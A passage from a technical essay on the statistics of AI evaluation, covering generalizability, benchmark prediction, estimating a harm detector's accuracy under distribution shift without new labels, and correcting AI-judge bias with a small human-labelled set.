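σ²_p / (σ²_p + σ²_pj)

where σ²_pj is the variance from judges favouring different models. For scores on a fixed scale on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the ceiling was 0.798 if the judge came from a group of six current models. Adding three others to the group, one of them deliberately weak, lowered it to 0.600. When judges instead compared two answers side by side, the ceiling was 0.986, so changing the scoring method helped far more than extra items could.

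*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot across the factors that vary in deployment. To be useful, the pilot needs several levels of each random facet. Kishore's example had only three rating models, and its estimate of the variance due to differences in their strictness was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

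### Kernel external validity

Generalizability theory works with numerical scores, but many studies report a ranking or a winner. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) proposes a measure that works for all of these. It defines a study's external validity as the probability that the results of two independent repetitions, each using the same number of tasks drawn from the same pool, agree within a chosen tolerance.

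Whether two results agree depends on the research question. Matteucci and Neumann express that question as a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two results are and equals 1 when they match in every relevant respect.

| Question | Kernel | What makes two results similar |
|---|---|---|
| Does one model keep its place? | Borda | The model is level with or ahead of a similar number of others |
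| Are the best models the same? | Jaccard | The top groups overlap |
| Is the whole ranking the same? | Mallows | Few pairs of models change order |
| Are the raw scores the same? | RBF | The scores are close |

Let one team's results be x₁ to xₙ and the other's x′₁ to x′ₙ. The distance between the two studies is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + mean k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2 · mean k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

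The means run over all pairs, and the distance is zero if both studies have the same mix of results. With P as the distribution of results in the pool and ε as the tolerance, kernel external validity is

Eₙ(P, ε) = Pr(MMD ≤ ε)

Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of the tasks in a pool and loses on the rest, and two studies each sample tasks from the pool to find out which model is better. With the Jaccard kernel, the MMD is √2 times the difference between A's share of wins in the two studies. Matteucci and Neumann set ε, the largest MMD that counts as agreement, by deciding how dissimilar two results may be. Allowing a dissimilarity of 5% gives ε = 0.316, so the two shares may differ by up to 22 percentage points. The probability that the studies agree is then 67% with five tasks each, about 85% with 20 and about 98% with 50.

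High kernel external validity means that another study of the same size would probably find a similar mix of results. It doesn't mean that the same model would win on the next task. Any pool reaches high validity if the studies are large enough, but even with 50 tasks, model A still loses on 40% of new ones.

To plan a study, researchers can estimate the necessary size from a pilot:

1. They run N experiments, for instance on ten datasets.
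2. They resample pairs of smaller studies from the results and find the 95th percentile of the MMD at each size n.
3. They fit the curve c/√n to those percentiles, since the MMD shrinks with the square root of the study size.
4. They calculate the size at which the curve reaches the tolerance, n* = (c/ε)². If n* is larger than N, they run more experiments and repeat the calculation.

In a simulated run with data from an earlier comparison of 32 ways to encode categorical data, this procedure stopped after 20 datasets with an estimate of n* = 13. With 30 or 40 datasets, the estimate was 12. Based on the results from all 40 datasets, studies of size 13 had a validity of 0.975, above the target of 0.95, although those 40 included the pilot datasets.

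Matteucci and Neumann also analysed BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, many with subtasks. They kept 45 of 55 models and 2,269 of 5,448 experimental conditions, because not every model had been run on every test. This left 24 combinations of task and number of worked examples in the prompt. In some combinations validity was close to 1 at any study size, which can happen when most models fail most subtasks and the rankings are full of ties. A stable ranking may therefore only mean that the task is too hard for the models. The analysis also treats the task as fixed and the subtasks as random, so it supports conclusions about further subtasks of the same task. A claim about language tasks in general would require treating the tasks as random too.

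### New models as a further facet

Many claims also generalise over models. Researchers who propose a training method usually test it on a few models and suggest that it will help other models too. Suppose the benefit varies with a standard deviation of 3 points between models and 4 points between tasks. Ignoring interactions and item noise, the variance of the average benefit over m models and k tasks is 9/m + 16/k. With two models and 50 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points. Increasing the number of tasks to 500 only reduces it to 2.1 points, while keeping 50 tasks and using ten models reduces it to 1.1.

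This calculation treats the models as a random sample, which is doubtful. Models from the same family share training data and methods, so ten of them may provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. Developers also usually want to know about the next model, which is likely to be stronger than any in the sample.

Benchmark prediction provides a direct test of what happens then. It estimates a new model's full score from its answers to a micro-benchmark and from older models' full results. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. The methods had full results for the older models but only 50 items for each new one. In one test, the researchers split the models at random. In the other, the weakest 50% served as the older models and the strongest 30% as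 the new ones. These are the average errors in percentage points for five of the methods:

| Method | Random split | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

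Regression fits the relation between scores on the 50 items and full scores among the weaker models, and that relation doesn't extend to the stronger ones. The plain average doesn't use the older models, so it works equally well in both tests. AIPW predicts the new model's answer to every item from the older models' answers, then adjusts the plain average using the difference between the predictions for the 50 chosen items and for the rest. If the predictions are poor, the adjustment adds little. For stronger models, AIPW still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its advantage shrank from 30.4% to 12.6%, and with 200 items it was only 2.3%.

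Zhang and colleagues also write that the plain average beats every other method if it uses twice as many items, even when the models are similar. But in their own averaged results, the plain average has an error of 3.3 points with 100 items, while the best regression method has an error of 2.7 with 50. Prediction can therefore save money on routine variants of known models, even if it is a poor way to evaluate a new top-scoring model.

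### What later work adds

Newer methods still have this difficulty. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, developed a better way to choose the items and fit the regression. On models similar to the older ones, its root-mean-square error was 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 for a plain average over randomly chosen items. On stronger models, its error rose to 11.4, compared with 3.8 for the random average and 3.6 for AIPW. On model families it had not been fitted to, the error hardly changed, from 1.90 to 1.92. The method's accuracy therefore seems to depend much more on whether new models have a familiar level of ability than on whether they come from a familiar developer.

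In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) compare the text of a new model's responses with stored responses from older models. They too tested on model families left out of the fitting. With 16 responses to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the average error was 6.6 points, against 8.7 for the plain average. But with 64 responses to a mathematics benchmark, the basic version's error was 7.0 points, against 3.9 for the plain average. Their proof that the method saves effort assumes that, with enough older models, some will closely resemble the new one. That assumption may well fail for a model stronger than all its predecessors.

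Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report more encouraging figures in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, where they predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from its scores on other benchmarks. They collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors accounted for most of the differences between models. They then predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

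Part of that improvement comes from counting each known score as an error of zero when taking the median. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the reported median is the third-smallest of the 15 actual prediction errors. The method may still be useful for deciding which benchmarks to run, but 2.6 points understates how far off a typical prediction is.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicts models' ability on harder items from how they solve easy ones. An AI judge compared newer models' solutions with those of models from the previous half-year. This reduced the squared error of the predictions by a factor of 5.3 relative to a baseline that assigns every new model the older models' average ability. That baseline is easy to beat when models keep improving, yet for mathematics and science the judge failed to beat it in four of ten test periods, including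 one in early 2026. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way.

### Whether the pool resembles future tasks

Each of these methods assumes that future tasks and models will resemble draws from the sampled pool. Matteucci and Neumann acknowledge that their estimates apply to the pool of conditions in a study, and extend to new conditions only if that pool is representative.

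Benchmark creators can rarely show that their tasks are a representative sample. Bean and colleagues found that few of them draw even their items at random. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 workplace tasks for AI agents, describes its tasks as abstractions of work patterns rather than a representative sample, and limits its claims for industry tasks to performance within the set. Other benchmark creators would do well to follow this example, because an interval for tasks in general is hard to interpret if nobody can say which tasks it covers.

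An evaluator who has a list of real tasks, such as a company's support requests from the past year, can test a random sample and make a claim about the whole list. To check whether the claim also holds for future tasks, the evaluator can set aside the newest tasks and predict the scores on them from the scores on the older ones. If scores on the older tasks have a standard deviation of 10 points and the predictions for ten new tasks are too high by an average of 15 points, the new tasks come from a different population.

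The detector's developers can do the same with chatbots, using results on older ones to forecast sensitivity on the most recently released ones. If all five chatbots in their sample answer short questions in English, testing 20 more of the same kind will narrow the interval, but it still won't apply to a chatbot that writes long stories in Spanish.

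## Estimating performance in a new setting without new labels

The operator of the second chatbot can easily collect thousands of its replies and run the detector on them, but having people label them is slow and expensive. Several methods combine these unlabelled replies with the 200 labelled ones from the first chatbot to estimate how well the detector works on the second. All of them depend on an assumption about how the two settings differ, because the correct labels for the second chatbot's replies are unknown.

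### Two settings that look identical

Suppose the second chatbot's replies are just like the first's, and one in ten declines to give dangerous information but then explains how to search for it. The detector never flags these replies, which are harmless under the first operator's policy. If they are also harmless under the second operator's policy, 40 of every 200 replies are harmful and the detector still catches 34 of them (85%). If they are harmful under the second policy, the number of harmful replies rises to 60 and the detector still catches only 34 (57%).

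The replies and the detector's scores are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only these and the original labels must give the same estimate in both. Its estimate of sensitivity will be wrong by at least 14 points in one of the two cases, however many unlabelled replies it uses.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in a new setting can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p(y | x) there, so no method works for every kind of shift. Even knowing that the change is either an input shift or a prevalence shift isn't enough. Suppose the detector flagged 21% of the first chatbot's replies but flags 10% of the second's. The table compares a pure prevalence shift with the simplest input shift, in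 which flagged and unflagged replies are each as likely to be harmful as before.

| | Input shift | Prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 85% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 81% | 53% |

### A bound on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h of a chosen type satisfies

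R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + ½ · d + 4 · √[(2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m] + λ

- R_old(h) is the classifier's error in the original setting.
- d, the divergence, measures how different the inputs look to classifiers of this type. Half of d is the largest change, from the original sample to the new one, in how often any two of them disagree.
- The square-root term allows for sampling error in d, given m unlabelled items from each setting. The VC dimension v measures how flexible the type of classifier is.
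- λ is the combined error, original plus new, of the single classifier that does best on both settings together.

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate d. An evaluator trains a classifier to tell original items from new ones, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. But λ depends on the new labels. In the example with two policies, the inputs are identical, so the divergence is zero. But if the policies differ, no single classifier can be right about search advice under both, so λ is at least 10 points. Adding 10 points to the original error of 7% gives 17%, which equals the detector's error under the stricter policy.

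The bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a number, because it separates a difference in inputs from a conflict between labels. Its numerical value is rarely useful because it is so large. With 10,000 unlabelled replies from each chatbot and a VC dimension of only 10, the sampling term alone is 57 points at 95% confidence. If a suitable classifier can tell the two chatbots apart with 80% accuracy on each, the divergence adds at least 60 points.

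### Reweighting the original items

Under input shift, the original labels are still right, but the items occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each item the weight

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

The expected error in the new setting is then the weighted error in the original one:

R_new(f) = E_old[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Suppose 160 of the 200 labelled replies are short answers and 40 are long stories, while 20% of the second chatbot's replies are short answers and 80% are long stories.

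| Style | Labelled replies | Classified correctly | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 160 | 156 (97.5%) | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |
| Long stories | 40 | 30 (75%) | 0.8/0.2 = 4 |

The weighted accuracy is (156 × 0.25 + 30 × 4)/200, or 79.5%, compared with 93% before weighting. The estimate is also much less precise, because it depends mainly on 40 replies. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision:

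n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw² = 200²/(160 × 0.25² + 40 × 4²) = 40,000/650 ≈ 62

This formula assumes that scores vary equally in both styles. Here they vary more among the long stories, so the true effective sample size is nearer 54, and the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 5.5. The effective sample size for sensitivity is even smaller, about 12 if only 8 of the 40 harmful replies are long stories.

Reweighting also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of item in the new setting must occur in the original one. If the 200 replies included no stories, no weights could make up for the missing stories. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses reweighting to predict a language model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an existing one. It treats highly variable weights as a warning and recommends responding by adding more varied items to the original benchmark.

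Another response is to weaken the weights. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising them to a power below 1, which makes the estimate more stable but corrects less for the shift. In the example, taking square roots gives weights of 0.5 and 2 and an effective sample size of 128. But the estimated accuracy becomes 86%, about 7 points too high if the original weights were right.

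Real shifts rarely involve just two distinct styles, so evaluators usually estimate the weights with a classifier that distinguishes new items from old ones. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly, the two sets overlap very little and a few items will get very large weights.

Even perfect weights give a wrong answer if the shift has another cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, users became less active. In another, a data fault recorded zero activity for half of them, although their behaviour hadn't changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels.

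| Cause | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting counted active users with missing records as inactive, so it did worse than assuming nothing had changed. A chatbot operator could make the same mistake if a logging fault cut long replies short. Leest and colleagues recommend using records from the data pipeline to determine the cause, which can't be identified from the inputs alone.

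Retraining the detector on reweighted data carries a further risk. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that reweighting the training data can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks can't be told apart without new labels. Estimating the error of a finished detector is easier, because with exact weights and full overlap the estimate is correct on average.

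### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed an estimator that uses the model's own confidence. For the detector, confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses, so a score of 0.3 means 70% confidence that a reply is harmless. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on the labelled original items. The detector gets 14 of 200 wrong, or 7%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 7% of those items fall below. Suppose 14 replies have a confidence below 0.65.
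3. Count how many unlabelled new items fall below the same threshold. If 900 of 5,000 do, the estimated error is 18%.

The 14 least confident replies don't have to be the 14 that the detector got wrong. If the detector classified 5 of them correctly, it must have made 5 mistakes above the threshold, so the number of replies below the threshold still equals the total number of mistakes. The estimate is accurate in the new setting exactly when the number of mistakes above the threshold still equals the number of correct answers below it.

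In the original experiments, the average error was 0.8 points for new versions of ImageNet and 1.6 for Amazon reviews. It was 7.1 points for detecting toxicity in the online comments of CivilComments, the closest of these tasks to detecting harmful replies. For new images of unfamiliar subgroups of familiar classes, it ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets. Garg and colleagues also describe a simple case in which the method overestimates accuracy because the new items lie closer to the boundary between the classes.

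The obvious danger is that the detector will be confidently wrong about a new kind of item. If it gives harmful stories a score of 0.02, the method counts them as correctly classified. The method also estimates accuracy, which can be a poor guide to sensitivity. If 1% of replies are harmful, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate but misses every harmful reply.

### Agreement between models

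When several models are available, their agreement can replace some of the missing information. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, built on the finding that models' original and new accuracies often lie on a line. They found that the share of items on which two neural networks give the same answer often follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. Their simpler estimator works as follows:

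1. Measure each model's accuracy on the labelled original items.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the original items and on the new ones.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line that predicts new agreement from original agreement.
4. If the line fits well, apply it to each model's original accuracy.

If the line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3, a detector with an original accuracy of 93% should have a new accuracy of about 85%. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data. It needs at least three models. Here are its average errors in percentage points, with those of average thresholded confidence (ATC) for comparison:

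| New data | R² of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt version | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tumour images, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

Baek and colleagues stress that the fit of the agreement line shows in advance whether to trust the estimate. This check is useful, and would have given reason not to use the method on the tumour and wildlife images. But it can miss a problem. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line fits almost perfectly, yet its slope is 0.84 while the accuracy line's slope is 0.77, and that difference can't be detected without labels.

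The method also fails if all the models make the same mistake on the new data. Suppose 10% of the second chatbot's replies are harmful stories that every detector misses. The detectors agree on all of these replies, so the misses don't lower the estimate.

### Tests on language models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested both estimators on GPT-2, OPT and Llama-family models trained further on specific tasks. For models trained on SQuAD and tested on questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 3.6% of the true score, and ATC's by 24.4%. ALine-D needed a varied group of models, because copies of one model that differed only in the order of their training data agreed too often on new data. Agreement was also unreliable for models used without task-specific training, which is how people use most chatbots.

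*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Because of such shared mistakes, agreement itself can't be treated as a measure of accuracy. Agreement-on-the-line can still hold if the mistakes follow the same pattern in both settings.

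Confidence estimates can also become unreliable under distribution shift. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that estimators trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly learn which kinds of question are easy, and this knowledge doesn't transfer to new kinds. The average log-probability of the words in the model's answer, which needs no such training, remained substantially more reliable. The formal guarantee behind the method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* also no longer applies once the questions come from a different distribution.

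*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to relying only on the tested model's outputs, and adds a second, general-purpose model as a reference. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, also used separate language models, to predict a classifier's errors in 15 domains. Their predictions ranked the domains by accuracy better than measures of data drift did. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between domains and when the predicted errors matched the classifier's real ones. An operator needs labels to check whether the errors match.

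### Predicting correctness from a model's internals

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, looked for a signal in how a model reaches its answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. In one, a sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model must give the other name. Earlier research had shown that models solve this by working out whether the unrepeated name came first or second. The best-performing method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still does so:

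1. Locate the part of the model's activations that carries the position, first or second.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and record that part.
3. Copy it into the model while it processes old sentences that it had answered correctly.
4. Check whether the model now picks the name in the position that its answer to the new sentence implies. The more consistently it does, the more likely that answer is to be correct.

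The researchers then changed details that shouldn't affect the right answer, in two ways for each task. Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. AUROC here measures how well each method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The table shows one setting per task. The probe uses activations from the last token of the prompt.

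| Task | Change | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the unrepeated name | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Judge if a price is in a range | Another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name a city's country | Examples all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Answer MMLU questions | A misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
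| Refuse questions about Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

On the city task, the researchers also varied which country the examples came from. As the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 72%, the best confidence score's AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's AUROC stayed at 0.93.

This is good evidence that some internal signals remain informative under changes that make confidence misleading, but it is far from an estimate of accuracy in a new setting. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and a good ranking doesn't show how many answers are right. The task was also the same in every setting, so the results don't cover labelling shift. The method requires knowing how the model solves the task. For ordinary MMLU questions, which cover many subjects, that knowledge was very incomplete, and confidence scores did slightly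 better (0.810 against 0.785). To use the method, an operator would need a comparable account of how the detector recognises harm.

### Using a few labels to check the estimate

A small labelled sample of the second chatbot's replies can test the assumption behind each estimate. The sample is more useful if it is drawn at random within groups of replies for which the assumption implies a clear result.

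| Estimate | Replies to label | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Some of each style | Accuracy within a style differs from the original |
| Average thresholded confidence | Some on each side of the threshold | Confident mistakes and unconfident correct answers no longer balance |
| Agreement between models | Some on which all the detectors agree | The detectors share many more mistakes than before |
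| Internal features | Some with high predicted correctness | Many of the detector's answers are wrong |

The operator can test the predicted accuracy directly by labeling a random sample of all replies. Suppose the agreement line predicts an accuracy of 85% and the operator labels 50 replies. If the detector is right on 33 of them, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 52% to 78%, and the operator should reject the prediction. If it is right on 41, the interval runs from 69% to 90%, so the prediction could be correct or 15 points too high.

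Labels are more useful when the operator already suspects a particular failure. Suppose the detector leaves 4,000 stories unflagged, nearly all with high confidence, and people find 6 harmful ones in a random sample of 50. The interval for the harmful share runs from about 6% to 24%, so the detector has probably missed between 220 and 950 harmful stories that the confidence method counted as correctly classified.

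## Using an AI judge with a small human-labelled set

The operator can use the detector as a judge to count the second chatbot's harmful replies, instead of having people label the replies. Suppose the detector checks 100,000 new replies and flags 10% of them. The margin of error on that 10% is only 0.2 points, but it doesn't account for any difference between the share the detector flags and the share people would label harmful.

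The 200 original replies can help correct the count because both people and the detector have labelled them. Such a set is a correction set, which many papers call a calibration set.

### Judge bias

Let θ be the share of replies that people would label harmful, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags θ · Se harmful replies and (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) harmless ones, so the expected share of flagged replies is

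p = θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

The bias, p − θ, equals the share of replies that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. With the detector's sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 95%, these cancel when 25% of replies are harmful. If only 5% are harmful, the detector flags 9%, and if half are harmful, it flags 45%. Judging more replies brings the measured share closer to p but doesn't reduce the bias.

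The bias can be large when harm is rare. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an AI grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about whether a reply fell into a given category of harm. People said yes in 146 cases (2.9%). The grader said yes in 303 (6.1%), and people agreed with only 70 of those.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges comparing two answers favoured whichever came first, and that they could prefer longer answers that were no better. The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge 12 versions of its prompt, and the measured rate of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A correction therefore applies to one judge with one prompt. If either changes, the operator has to run the new version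 on the correction set, but can reuse the human labels.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ̂ = (p̂ + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

For the second chatbot, this is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1), or 6.25%. The denominator, here 0.8, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

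The correction set gives only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so their uncertainty carries over to the result. With n judged replies and a correction set of m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones, the variance is approximately

[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ̂² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/J²

Unlimited traffic removes only the first term. With 160 harmless and 40 harmful replies, the remaining terms give a standard error of 2.1 points, so the estimate of 6.25% has a margin of about 4 points either way. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, whose interval runs from 2.6% to 9.6%. If the true rate were 9.6%, almost all the new flags would be false alarms.

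### The difference estimator and conditional calibration

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with many model predictions. Its basic form, the difference estimator, measures the judge's average error on the correction set and subtracts it from the new score. The detector flagged 21% of the original replies and people labelled 20% harmful, so the detector overcounted by 1 point. Subtracting that point gives an estimate of 9% for the second chatbot.

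Conditional calibration uses the share of replies that are harmful under each of the judge's verdicts. In the correction set, 34 of 42 flagged replies were harmful (81%), as were 6 of 158 unflagged ones (3.8%). With 10% of the new replies flagged, the estimated share of harmful replies is 0.10 × 81% + 0.90 × 3.8%, or about 11.5%.

| Method | What it assumes stays constant | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
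| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 6.25% |
| Difference estimator | The judge's average error | 9% |
| Conditional calibration | The harmful share among flagged and among unflagged replies | 11.5% |

All three methods start from the 20% harm rate in the correction set, but they subtract different amounts for the 11-point drop in the flag rate, from 21% to 10%. If sensitivity and specificity are constant, a 1-point drop in the harm rate lowers the flag rate by only 0.8 points, so the 11-point drop in flags implies a drop in harm of 11/0.8, or 13.75 points. The difference estimator subtracts 11 points. Under conditional calibration, a flagged reply is 77 points more likely to be harmful than an unflagged one, so this method subtracts 0.77 × 11, or about 8.5 points.

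We can't tell from the correction set which estimate is right. The 6.25% estimate fits the pure prevalence shift described earlier, and the 11.5% estimate fits the simple input shift. Under the prevalence shift, the difference estimator is too high because it applies the net error from the original replies, where the detector's 6 misses and 8 false alarms nearly cancelled. At a prevalence of 6.25%, there are five false alarms for every miss.

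How the human-labelled set is chosen also limits which correction method an evaluator can use. To check a judge of harmful replies, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) had people label 100 replies that the judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. They found 1 false alarm and 13 misses. Such a sample gives the error rate of each verdict, which conditional calibration requires, but not the judge's sensitivity, the share of all unsafe replies that it catches. The judge caught 99 of the 112 unsafe replies in the sample (88%), but that figure depends on the even split between verdicts. If the judge calls 10% of a model's replies unsafe and 13% of the rest are also unsafe, the real rate is about 22% and the judge catches fewer than half of the unsafe replies. The study describes its harm rates as "mild under-estimates", which may be true for models with many flagged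 replies but could be badly wrong for models with few.

### Tests of the Rogan-Gladen correction

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI judges. Their confidence interval adds a few imaginary items to each count, much as Wilson's does. They simulated a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, with 1,000 judged answers and a correction set of 200. They ran 10,000 simulations at each true accuracy from 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 points. Nominal 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every value tested.

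Lee and colleagues state that about 200 correction items give an interval narrower than 10 points in one case, where this judge accepts 30% of answers. That figure is a poor general guide. This judge would accept 30% of answers even if every answer were wrong, so the corrected estimate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Their published formula also gives a width of about 13 points for 200 items split equally between right and wrong answers, and about 18 points for a judge that accepts 60% of answers.

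An unequal split can narrow the interval. For a judge with high sensitivity and specificity, the best ratio of negative to positive items is roughly

m₀/m₁ = (1/p̂ − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten items of each kind, then using this ratio for the rest. In the case above, the ratio gives about 160 wrong answers and 40 right ones, and narrows the interval from 13 points to 11. For the detector, the ratio is 5.2, or 168 harmless replies and 32 harmful ones. The existing split of 160 and 40 is so close to this that changing it would hardly help. Halving the margin to 2 points would take about 800 labels. The rule is hard to follow when harm is rare, because nobody knows which replies are harmful until people label them.

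Lee and colleagues then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. They estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and corrected the estimates using a random 10% of the human votes. Over 100 random splits, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

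The correction can improve a ranking, but the noise it adds can also make one worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never ranked all six models correctly, while the corrected scores did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores ranked them correctly in 86% of splits, and the correction reduced this to 46%. When 40% of the votes went into the correction set, the corrected scores did better, at 75% against 61% for the raw scores.

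An alternative is to have people label a random sample from the target setting and not use the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge's estimate has lower variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both. At 90%, its corrected estimate has lower variance only if the true share is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another collection of comparisons between models, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the judge.

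The detector doesn't meet the condition either. If 6.25% of the second chatbot's replies are harmful, people could label a random sample of 200 replies and estimate that share to within 3.4 points, without assuming anything about the detector. The corrected judge has a margin of 4 points, so its main advantage is that the operator already has the 200 labels.

### Combining new labels with the judge

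An operator who does pay for new labels can still use the judge to make them more informative. The tuned form of prediction-powered inference, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled share ȳ in a random sample of the new replies and adjusts it:

θ̂ = ȳ + λ · (share flagged in all new replies − share flagged in the labelled sample)

If the sample contains too many flagged replies, the adjustment lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. The table gives the margins for 200 randomly chosen labelled replies from the second chatbot and unlimited judged ones, assuming that 6.25% of replies are harmful and the detector's error rates are unchanged.

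| Method | Margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0 |
| Human labels alone | 3.4 |
| Difference estimator | 3.2 |
| Tuned difference estimator | 2.6 |

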